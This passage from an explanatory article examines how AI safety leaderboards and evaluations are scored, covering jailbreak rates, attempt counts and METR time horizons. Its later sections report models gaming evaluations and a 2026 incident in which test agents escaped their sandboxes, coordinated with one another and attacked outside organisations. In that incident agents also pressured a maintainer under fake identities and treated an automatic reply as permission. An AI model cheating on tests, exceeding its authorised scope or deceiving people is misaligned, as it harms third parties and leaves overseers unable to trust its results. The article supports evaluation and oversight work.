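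The importance of such a discovery would also depend on what the jailbreak unlocked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating individual jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3, for how much capability the jailbreak adds, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A leaderboard could use a similar scale to avoid treating narrow and general flaws as equal, but the Forum advises against relying on the draft for now.

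### What the search may have missed

A clean record also depends on whether the judge recognises failures. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses, then recheck those where their labels differed from the automated judge's. The judge had missed 24% of the responses that people considered jailbroken, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of successful jailbreaks at random, a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67%, which is below the threshold.

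The misses probably weren't that evenly spread. The judge also missed 27% of successes in the explosives domain, where the search still found universal jailbreaks on both Grok and Gemini. In biology, ten expert-guided combinations met the threshold on the older Grok 4.3. The four-way tie in biology may therefore be real, but the zeros are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The judge's miss rate on Claude and GPT is unknown because people found no jailbroken responses among the 200 they checked from those two families.

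The leaderboard also can't show whether the top two companies are improving, because their previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either. The test does show a change for xAI, whose models had failures to count. Grok 4.3 had ten biology jailbreaks and Grok 4.5 had none, but in each of the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out. By November 20, 2026, its *News* page listed no new edition, though the leaderboard could have changed without an announcement. On November 9, FAR.AI published a separate test in which Kimi K3.1 Pro gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The four companies on the leaderboard have also released newer models since July. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an article about a leaderboard from the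 startup Gray Swan, names several of them.

### Why one failure outweighs a thousand successes

A long clean record changes a reasonable person's opinion slowly, while a single failure can change it immediately. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that makes it fail once in 1,000 runs. Otherwise it is sound and fails once in 100,000. The odds that it is flawed start at 0.1 to 0.9. After 1,000 clean runs they are

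(0.1/0.9) × (0.999^1000 / 0.99999^1000) ≈ 0.111 × 0.371 ≈ 0.041.

The thousand successes reduce the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 4%. This change is fairly small because even a flawed model would pass all thousand tests 37% of the time.

A flawed model is 100 times as likely as a sound one to fail on any given run, so if the next run fails, the odds that the model is flawed rise from 0.041 to 4.1, and the probability rises from 4% to about 80%. It would then take around 4,650 more clean runs to bring the probability back to 4%.

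This doesn't make the reader irrational or the first estimate wrong. At the 4% stage, the chance of a failure on the next run is about 1 in 20,000, so a large jump is very unlikely. A ranking based on such estimates would stay stable for long periods and then shift abruptly, even if the model never changed.

The size of the jump depends on the starting estimate of the chance of a flaw. If that had been 1% instead of 10%, the same thousand successes and one failure would leave it at 27%. The jump is also justified only if the failure is real. FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that people considered harmless, which would produce about 23 false alarms in 1,000 harmless runs. A flag from such a judge would mean very little until a person confirmed it. FAR.AI's 75% threshold gives some protection, since a few false alarms aren't enough to make a combination count as a universal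 jailbreak.

### When more attempts reverse the order

FAR.AI's measure estimates how much an attacker needs to search. An attack success rate is measured over a fixed number of attempts, and changing that number can raise two models' scores and also reverse their order.

Suppose the model Ash gives harmful help 1% of the time on every request. Another model, Birch, gives it half the time on 5% of requests and never on the others. Over N independent attempts per request, Ash's attack success rate is 1 − 0.99^N and Birch's is 0.05 × (1 − 0.5^N).

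| Attempts per request | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 5.0% |

Ash looks safer up to four attempts, and Birch looks safer from five onwards. Both rankings are correct. If people send each request once, Ash gives harmful help less often overall. An attacker who keeps retrying will get harmful help more often from Ash, unless the request is among the 5% on which Birch is weak.

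In general, a benchmark's score after N attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^N over all requests, where θ is the chance that a particular request succeeds on one attempt. The score therefore depends on how θ varies between requests as well as on its average. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The expected success rate after N attempts is then

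1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this is close to

1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

The number α controls how fast the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls as attempts increase. Making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about a tenth of its previous value if α is 1, and to about a third if α is 0.5. The formula implies that every request will eventually succeed, so it suits a model like Ash better than one like Birch, which never gives harmful help on 95% of requests.

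Gray Swan's tracker reports how often an attacker using prompt injection compromises a model within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at 2.3%, and an open model from Nvidia did worst at 94.3%. If every attack on Argon has the same chance of success, its rate would rise to about 14% within 100 attacks. If its weakness lies in a few scenarios that break almost at once, the rate would stay near 2.3%. Gemini 4 Carbon is only 0.2 points behind, so the two could easily change places with a different number of attacks. Publishing the rate at two or three attempt counts would help readers tell these cases apart.

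Extra attempts can also work in a model's favour. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, had 32 models from seven families write 100 programs for each of 119 tasks. They measured the gap between how often the code works and how often it both works and passes a security test. They reported this gap for 1 and 50 attempts per task, counting a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

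At one attempt, Google's newest flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had not significantly narrowed the gap compared with the family's first model. Every family had narrowed it significantly at either one or 50 attempts, or both, so Google's improvement must have appeared at 50. The single-attempt result is more relevant to a developer who accepts the first program. The 50-attempt result shows what the model can do at its best, which helps a developer only if they can identify the secure program.

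### One answer per request

Many safety benchmarks collect only one response to each request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested this practice by sending 876 harmful requests to each of four small open-weight models 20 times. The 20 runs used five random seeds at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. An AI judge classified each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

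Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one kind of verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest temperature. Larsen therefore recommends one sample per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The judge's inconsistent classifications caused some of the instability. Copyright requests were much less stable than any other type, and were also the most sensitive to the judge's wording in Zhang's HarmBench experiment.

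A model can refuse often and still respond inconsistently. Qwen 3 8B had the highest refusal rate, at 92.5%, but its verdict changed on 28% of requests. Gemma 3 12B had the lowest, at 78.5%, and its verdict changed on only 18%. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern. Partial help also counts as a change, so a less consistent model isn't necessarily more dangerous.

A request that produces harmful help one time in five will usually look safe in a single run, but some similar requests will look unsafe, and over hundreds of requests the total will be close to the true average. The 92.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that a single run gets a model's overall score wrong by 7.5 points. A single run gives a reasonable estimate of how often a model fails on one attempt, but it often misses requests that fail only occasionally, and a persistent attacker can exploit those by asking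 again.

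## How cheating gave one model three possible ranks

In June 2026, the evaluation group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model the group had tested with the same basic software. Depending on how the cheating is counted, the results suggest that Sol can complete tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

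This test measures capability, but its result matters for safety because it helps show whether a model could automate AI research. Cheating is itself a safety concern.

### How the time horizon works

A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, which models usually finish several times faster than people do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity first do most of the tasks while being timed. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

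METR (2026) fits a curve to these results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The curve has the same S shape as the ones behind the Epoch index and Chatbot Arena.

A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, roughly what the published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, should complete 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the success rate on long tasks moves the horizon a great deal. With the same β, raising the predicted success rate on 16-hour tasks from 45% to 85%, which is less than double, lengthens the horizon from 11.3 hours to 270 hours, a factor of 24.

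There also aren't many long tasks to fit the curve to. The tests of Sol used a set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. Only 31 of them take eight hours or more, and only five of those have measured human times rather than estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours, so any horizon beyond that is an extrapolation.

### Three scores for the same model

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before settling the score. A cheating run normally counts as a failure.

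The table gives Sol's results under the standard rule and two alternatives. The last column compares Sol with Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. The comparison uses 16 hours for Mythos.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval | Sol's place among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | third |
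| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | first |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | first |

Sol could also rank second, because the figure for Mythos's horizon is only a lower limit. If Mythos's true horizon were 100 hours, Sol would rank third under the first rule, second under the second rule and first under the third.

The two first places, however, come from an uneven comparison, because the figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos follow the standard rule. Counting their cheating runs as successes would probably raise their horizons too. Sol would most likely gain more, since it cheated more, but these figures are not enough to determine the full order under the lenient rule.

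Sol's third place is also uncertain. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes Sol's 11.3 hours as roughly on a par with Opus 4.6. That is fair, because Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, so a gap of less than an hour means very little. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of tasks hard enough for the newest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes another METR researcher, David Rein, as calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

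METR doesn't consider any of Sol's three figures robust. The intervals come from a bootstrap that redraws groups of related tasks, then individual tasks, then attempts. They reflect uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from luck, but not from the choice of scoring rule. That is why the interval under the standard rule, 5 to 40 hours, excludes both other estimates. Someone who saw only that interval would badly underestimate how uncertain Sol's rank was.

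METR thought Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That seems sensible, since the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, going from 16 hours to 270 would take about 16 months, and Sol would have had to do it in one release. OpenAI had to approve the published evaluation, but METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

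GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, had shown the same effect on a smaller scale. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item by Smith, reports that the model reached 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if cheating runs counted. The first figure is less than half of Opus 4.6's, and the second is slightly above it.

### The case for each rule

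Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It passes honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if the testers count cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success, and 50% if they discard those runs. The testers want to know how often the model would have passed if it hadn't cheated. That rate must lie between 30% (if all four cheating runs would otherwise have failed) and 70% (if all four would have passed).

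Counting cheating as failure gives a model credit only for work it has shown it can do within the rules. It also keeps a new model comparable with older ones that METR scored the same way. But a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, so the rule can underestimate the model's ability. Underestimating ability is the more dangerous mistake if a company or government uses the score to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

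Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its honest attempts. This is doubtful, because a model is probably more likely to cheat when it can't find a proper solution. If so, discarding removes mostly failures and makes the model look better than it is. It also leaves no data for a task when the model cheats on every attempt. This happened with Sol on several informative long tasks, which is partly why the upper end of METR's interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

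The argument for counting cheating as success is that finding a loophole takes skill, and an AI system that causes trouble in the real world won't necessarily follow rules. Counting it has some merit as a measure of what a model might achieve by any means, but it doesn't give a meaningful time horizon, because the human times are for doing the task properly. If a task takes 16 hours to do properly but an expert could finish it in ten minutes with a shortcut, a model that takes the shortcut has not shown that it can do 16 hours' work.

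Counting cheating as failure is the best of the three rules for a ranking, provided that the cheating rate appears beside the score. The most lenient score is also useful for decisions about safeguards, because the standard score may be too low. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would be better than any of these rules, since a loophole is a fault in the test, like the unfair problems in SWE-bench. Clearer instructions might also help, because METR believes that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

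### A correction that lowered scores without a retest

A time horizon may also change after the runs are over for reasons other than cheating. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The fit was supposed to choose the h and β that made the observed passes and failures most probable, but the calculation also subtracted a penalty of β², which favoured shallow curves. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so most of the data lie at lengths well below its horizon. If the curve through those data is too shallow, it reaches 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the horizon. For weak models, the estimated horizon tended to be too short. The correction made the penalty too small relative to the data to have any practical effect.

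Opus 4.6 still led after the correction, at 11 hours 59 minutes, about twice the figure that Lee gives for the previous leader, GPT-5.2. The news site Aigazine had reported about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. If one model's horizon falls by 20% and another's doesn't change, they can swap places only if the first was less than 25% ahead, and Opus 4.6 had a much larger lead. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex were close enough that the correction could have reversed their order, but they were already statistically tied.

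Other reasonable choices also change the scores. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them lowers the Opus 4.6 estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes the drop mostly to a few tasks on which the model did unusually well, apparently without having memorised them. Fitting different curves to the same Opus 4.6 results varied its horizon by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of at least 24 for Sol under different scoring rules.

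In one of these checks, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Without the few failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length. Similarly, marking a cheating run on an easy task as a failure could lengthen a strong model's horizon. The standard rule of counting cheating runs as failures is therefore not always the strictest, although it was for Sol.

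METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five other tasks, including one on improving the training of a small language model and another on judging conceptual arguments. A larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. Newsroom America reports that it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Longer tasks should make it easier to tell the best models apart, but testers will still have to decide how to score a model that cheats.

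### Cheating in British cyber tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The models worked on cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer system. The tasks involved hacking within set limits, and AISI counted any step outside those limits as cheating. Another AI model read the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat.

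Every model tried to cheat in some of its runs, often by several methods. Sometimes a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, then took it anyway.

AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by checking it against cases that people had found. Even with a perfect monitor, small gaps between the models' cheating rates could be due to chance. If two models each did 500 runs and cheated in about a tenth of them, their rates would have to differ by nearly four percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

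The monitor may also have found cheating more easily in some models than in others. It read the models' reasoning as well as their actions, but AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote reasoning for the step that counted as cheating. If the monitor relied heavily on reasoning, it would have missed more cheating by these three models. AISI treats all the rates as lower limits because it knows the monitor misses some cases.

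AISI has people read the transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes, to stop cheating from inflating the scores. It knows of no successful cheating in any result it has reported, but the readers could still have missed some. Asking the models isn't a reliable check, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Careful reading also takes time, and AISI expects to have less of it if companies release models faster.

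### One set of runs, two orders

The same transcripts can produce both a capability ranking and a conduct ranking. Suppose Ash and Birch each attempt 100 tasks. Ash solves 60 honestly, cheats on 14 and fails 26. Birch solves 50 honestly, cheats on 2 and fails 48. Ash ranks first for capability, whichever of the three rules the testers use, and Birch ranks first for conduct.

Real models can differ in the same way. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and it suspects that the details of training matter more. A more capable new model could therefore cheat more or less often than its predecessor, or just as often. In METR's tests, Sol had the worst cheating record of the public models run with the same software, although by the standard rule it was about as capable as Opus 4.6.

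A score that counts cheating as failure mixes ability with honesty. If Ash solved 49 tasks honestly and cheated on 25, it would rank just below Birch, and a reader couldn't tell from the score whether Ash was less capable or less honest. Separate columns for ability and honesty would show the difference.

A conduct ranking reflects only the cheating that testers detect. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Such a model would move up a conduct ranking whether it had stopped cheating or had become better at hiding it.

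## The incidents of summer 2026 and what they changed

The cheating that METR and AISI measured mostly stayed inside the tests. In July 2026, AI agents under test also attacked real organisations. These incidents are evidence about how safe the models are, but they are hard to turn into a ranking.

### Attacks that began as tests

In early July, OpenAI ran several models, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but many found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. From July 11 to 13, hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

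METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked so that they could fool it. They gained nothing from the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already found the right answer by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check how they found it.

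Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own security tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left an outside company's testing environment connected to the open internet. Calculating a failure rate from these incidents would require the number of test runs.

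AISI found its own incident on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI.

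### Seven hundred agents in one attack

The failure rate depends on which agents are counted. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board where the attack took shape, and that about 700 of them (58%) joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those 700 were only a few per cent of the total. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

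None of these rates describes a single model, because the counts combine several. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol contributed less.

The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it recognised that Hugging Face was not its target, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. If the 1,200 agents had decided independently, the 58% would have a margin of error of about 3 points. But the formula that converts a panel of judges into an equivalent number of independent judges also applies to agents. If the correlation between their decisions were only 0.1, the 1,200 agents would be equivalent to about ten independent ones, and at 0.5, to two.

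Even this is too generous, because all 1,200 had found the same board. Suppose agents set up a board in one test out of ten, and 700 of them then attack someone, while none do in the other nine tests. The long-run average is 70 attackers per test, but each test produces either none or 700. A tester who has seen a single test with 700 attackers knows that this can happen but knows very little about how often. For comparing models, the Hugging Face incident is close to a sample of one.

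Repeating the test would give a better estimate, but METR had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had quarantined. The agreed scope of the investigation also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, which would be the most important information for a ranking.

The choice of tasks also mattered. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that many of the agents that first went looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. The same models might not have attacked anyone if every task had been solvable.

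### Runs per model in AISI's incident

AISI tested seven models, and its report gives the number of runs for the two that misbehaved. Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Claude Mythos 5 must account for the other nine affected runs.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs with at least one | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) | 0 |

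The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. If the runs had been independent, chance would have divided the ten affected runs this unevenly between the two models only about 2% of the time. But if all nine affected Mythos 5 runs grew out of that one effort, each model had one independent failure, in 43 runs and in 35, and their failure rates don't meaningfully differ.

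The five models with clean records aren't necessarily safer than Mythos 5. If they split the 44 runs evenly, each had about nine. A model that misbehaves in 28% of its runs, which is a higher rate than Mythos 5's, would still get through nine runs without a failure one time in twenty.

Some prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits. The comparison is unfair to Mythos 5 if it received more of the faulty prompts than Sol did. The mistake doesn't explain every case, because some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI acknowledges that it hadn't specifically told agents to leave the wider internet alone or to avoid deceiving people.

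In AISI's earlier study of cheating, published on July 21, both Anthropic models cheated less often than all three OpenAI models. The Decoder gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are different models, so the same two models didn't switch places. But someone who ranked the companies by AISI's evidence on conduct would have put Anthropic ahead in July and OpenAI ahead two weeks later.

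### Which rankings moved

To check whether the incidents changed a leaderboard, a reader needs editions from before and after them that include some of the same models, which few of the safety leaderboards have.

| Leaderboard | What it measures | Before the incidents | After the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Companies' safety practices and record | Evidence up to June 3 | No new edition by early October |
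| F5 Labs' CASI | Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection | July list | August list, with one of 15 pairs reversed |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | July launch | No new edition listed by November 20 |

Only CASI allows a comparison, and that comparison isn't informative. The test probably changed in August, and the six models on both lists don't include Sol or Mythos 5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in the same month that AISI reported what Mythos 5 had done.

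CASI and FAR.AI both measure how well a model resists someone trying to misuse it. In the July incidents, nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face or deceive a maintainer. They had a legitimate task and chose means that no one had authorised. Sol can therefore share first place on FAR.AI's leaderboard, with no universal jailbreaks found, and still take part in an unauthorised attack. AISI had also turned off the classifiers, which help protect a released model from jailbreaks.

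The AI Safety Index is the ranking the incidents should affect. It grades companies, so its reviewers can hold OpenAI responsible for an internal model that appears on no public leaderboard, and one of its indicators covers how companies respond to safety incidents. The summer edition came out too early to reflect the July incidents, so the next edition will be the first to show how much weight the reviewers give them.

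### Delayed training and a suspended release

The incidents had a clearer effect on what companies and testers did. OpenAI delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It also isolated its test environments more strictly and used more computing power to monitor what models write as they reason. In the autumn, it suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the suspension to the risk that existing protections won't be enough for future models, though this may be the site's own inference.

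AISI now requires testers to justify internet access. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that every task has a solution. These are sensible precautions, but they make later results hard to compare with July's. If the next models cause fewer incidents at AISI, either better behaviour or better containment could explain it.

### Two tests that disagree about Astra

The incidents also led to new tests, which is the most direct way they could affect a ranking. OpenAI built one modelled on the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model goes beyond its authorised targets when a task is hard or impossible. AISI ran a simulation that put no live systems at risk and counted how often models completed a supply-chain attack, which involves getting malicious code into software that others rely on. Both tests compared Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

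| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond authorised targets | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious flags per 10,000 simulated coding tasks | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| AISI: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI cites the first result as evidence that Astra is its best-aligned model. The second row comes from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which reports 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra in 54,218 tasks. AISI's test reverses the order, and the older GPT-5.5 completed no attacks. The gap is probably too large to be chance. If each model did 48 runs, which would fit both of AISI's percentages, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times.

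Differences in skill may explain part of the disagreement. AISI's figure counts only completed attacks, and Astra is the more capable hacker. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the two older models.

Training is another possible cause. OpenAI says it sped up its alignment work after the Hugging Face attack, and a model trained on similar situations could do very well on a test built around the attack without behaving better elsewhere. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result, but that wouldn't explain a gap as large as 48 points against zero unless the test were badly designed.

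The wording of AISI's simulation probably mattered as well. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, which weakens the argument that it was more careful than the other two and was misled by the reply. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

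Neither test settles which model is safer, but AISI's result shows that OpenAI's 0% doesn't hold in every setting. Serious flags were also so rare in OpenAI's coding tasks that a test of ordinary size, with 400 tasks, would have a 45% chance of finding none for either model. It would then rank the two as equal.

AISI's published simulation results also don't show how the companies compare, because they cover only OpenAI models. Running Mythos 5 through the same simulation would provide far better evidence than comparing the two models' actions in July.

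### A hacking test that lasted one generation

Results on Zero Energy, AISI's newest capability test, changed very abruptly between models. The test simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

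A model's score can jump from 0% to 100% even if its skill improves steadily. The test has only one goal, so a model that gets nine tenths of the way scores the same as one that gets nowhere, and the score rises only when a model can finish the last step. The two Astra models now tie on success and differ only in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

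Zero Energy's simulated network also had a set-up mistake, which let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the claim that the network was well defended.

Some of the new testing was not a response to the incidents. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes several organisations that were already building harder hacking tests because the old ones were saturated. One of them, Irregular, released its benchmark in late June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

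### Whether the leaderboards were too slow

Critics of the main safety leaderboards can point to several early warnings that the leaderboards did not show. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. In June, METR reported that Sol had an unusually high cheating rate. On July 21, a week before it discovered its own incident, AISI described a model that ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems during a task that had accidentally been made impossible.

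But most of this evidence couldn't have changed a ranking. OpenAI's warning signs were internal, and the model mainly responsible for the attack wasn't in any ranking. METR's finding was public, but it came from a capability test, and there was no leaderboard for conduct to add it to.

The case for leaving the rankings alone is that the incidents depended on exposure as well as on the models. A company that runs thousands of agents on hard security tasks, reviews the records and publishes its findings will report more incidents than one that does none of this. A ranking by disclosed incidents would put Anthropic and OpenAI near the bottom, although they hold the top two places in the AI Safety Index. It might well put xAI, which is seventh in the index, above both.

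Such a ranking would also discourage disclosure. METR's investigators write that they worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

A quick reordering of the rankings would have relied on very incomplete evidence. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should establish, among other things, which models took part in an incident, which safeguards were on, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

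On balance, the maintainers of the existing leaderboards were right not to change their scores. A jailbreak score shouldn't fall because a model misbehaved in a way unrelated to jailbreaks. But this reasoning holds only if readers know how narrow the scores are, and a heading like "security" or "safety" doesn't make that obvious. A dated note about the incident beside the affected models would have warned readers without turning a single event into a score.

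The set-up also doesn't excuse everything the models did. METR found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical, and joined it anyway. Impossible tasks and open internet connections also exist outside laboratories. The incidents are strong evidence that these models can behave this way, but they are little help in determining which model does so most often.

### Less time to test

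Measuring how often a model misbehaves takes many runs and careful reading of the records, and evaluators report having less time for both. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days with a new model before its release instead of weeks. Several testers often have to share one connection with a usage limit, so they can't do many runs. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

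The costs are rising as well. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a security benchmark based on unpublished software flaws, which he would have to buy for $50,000 to $100,000 each. METR's study of the Hugging Face attack took three investigators six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied for free. The study covered one event and did not estimate how often such events occur.

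Some evaluators want to test models during training, because a model can do damage before its release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the most important barrier to harm. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, since the model that led it was never going to be released. Leaderboards that add models only after release would not have included that model, however often they were updated.
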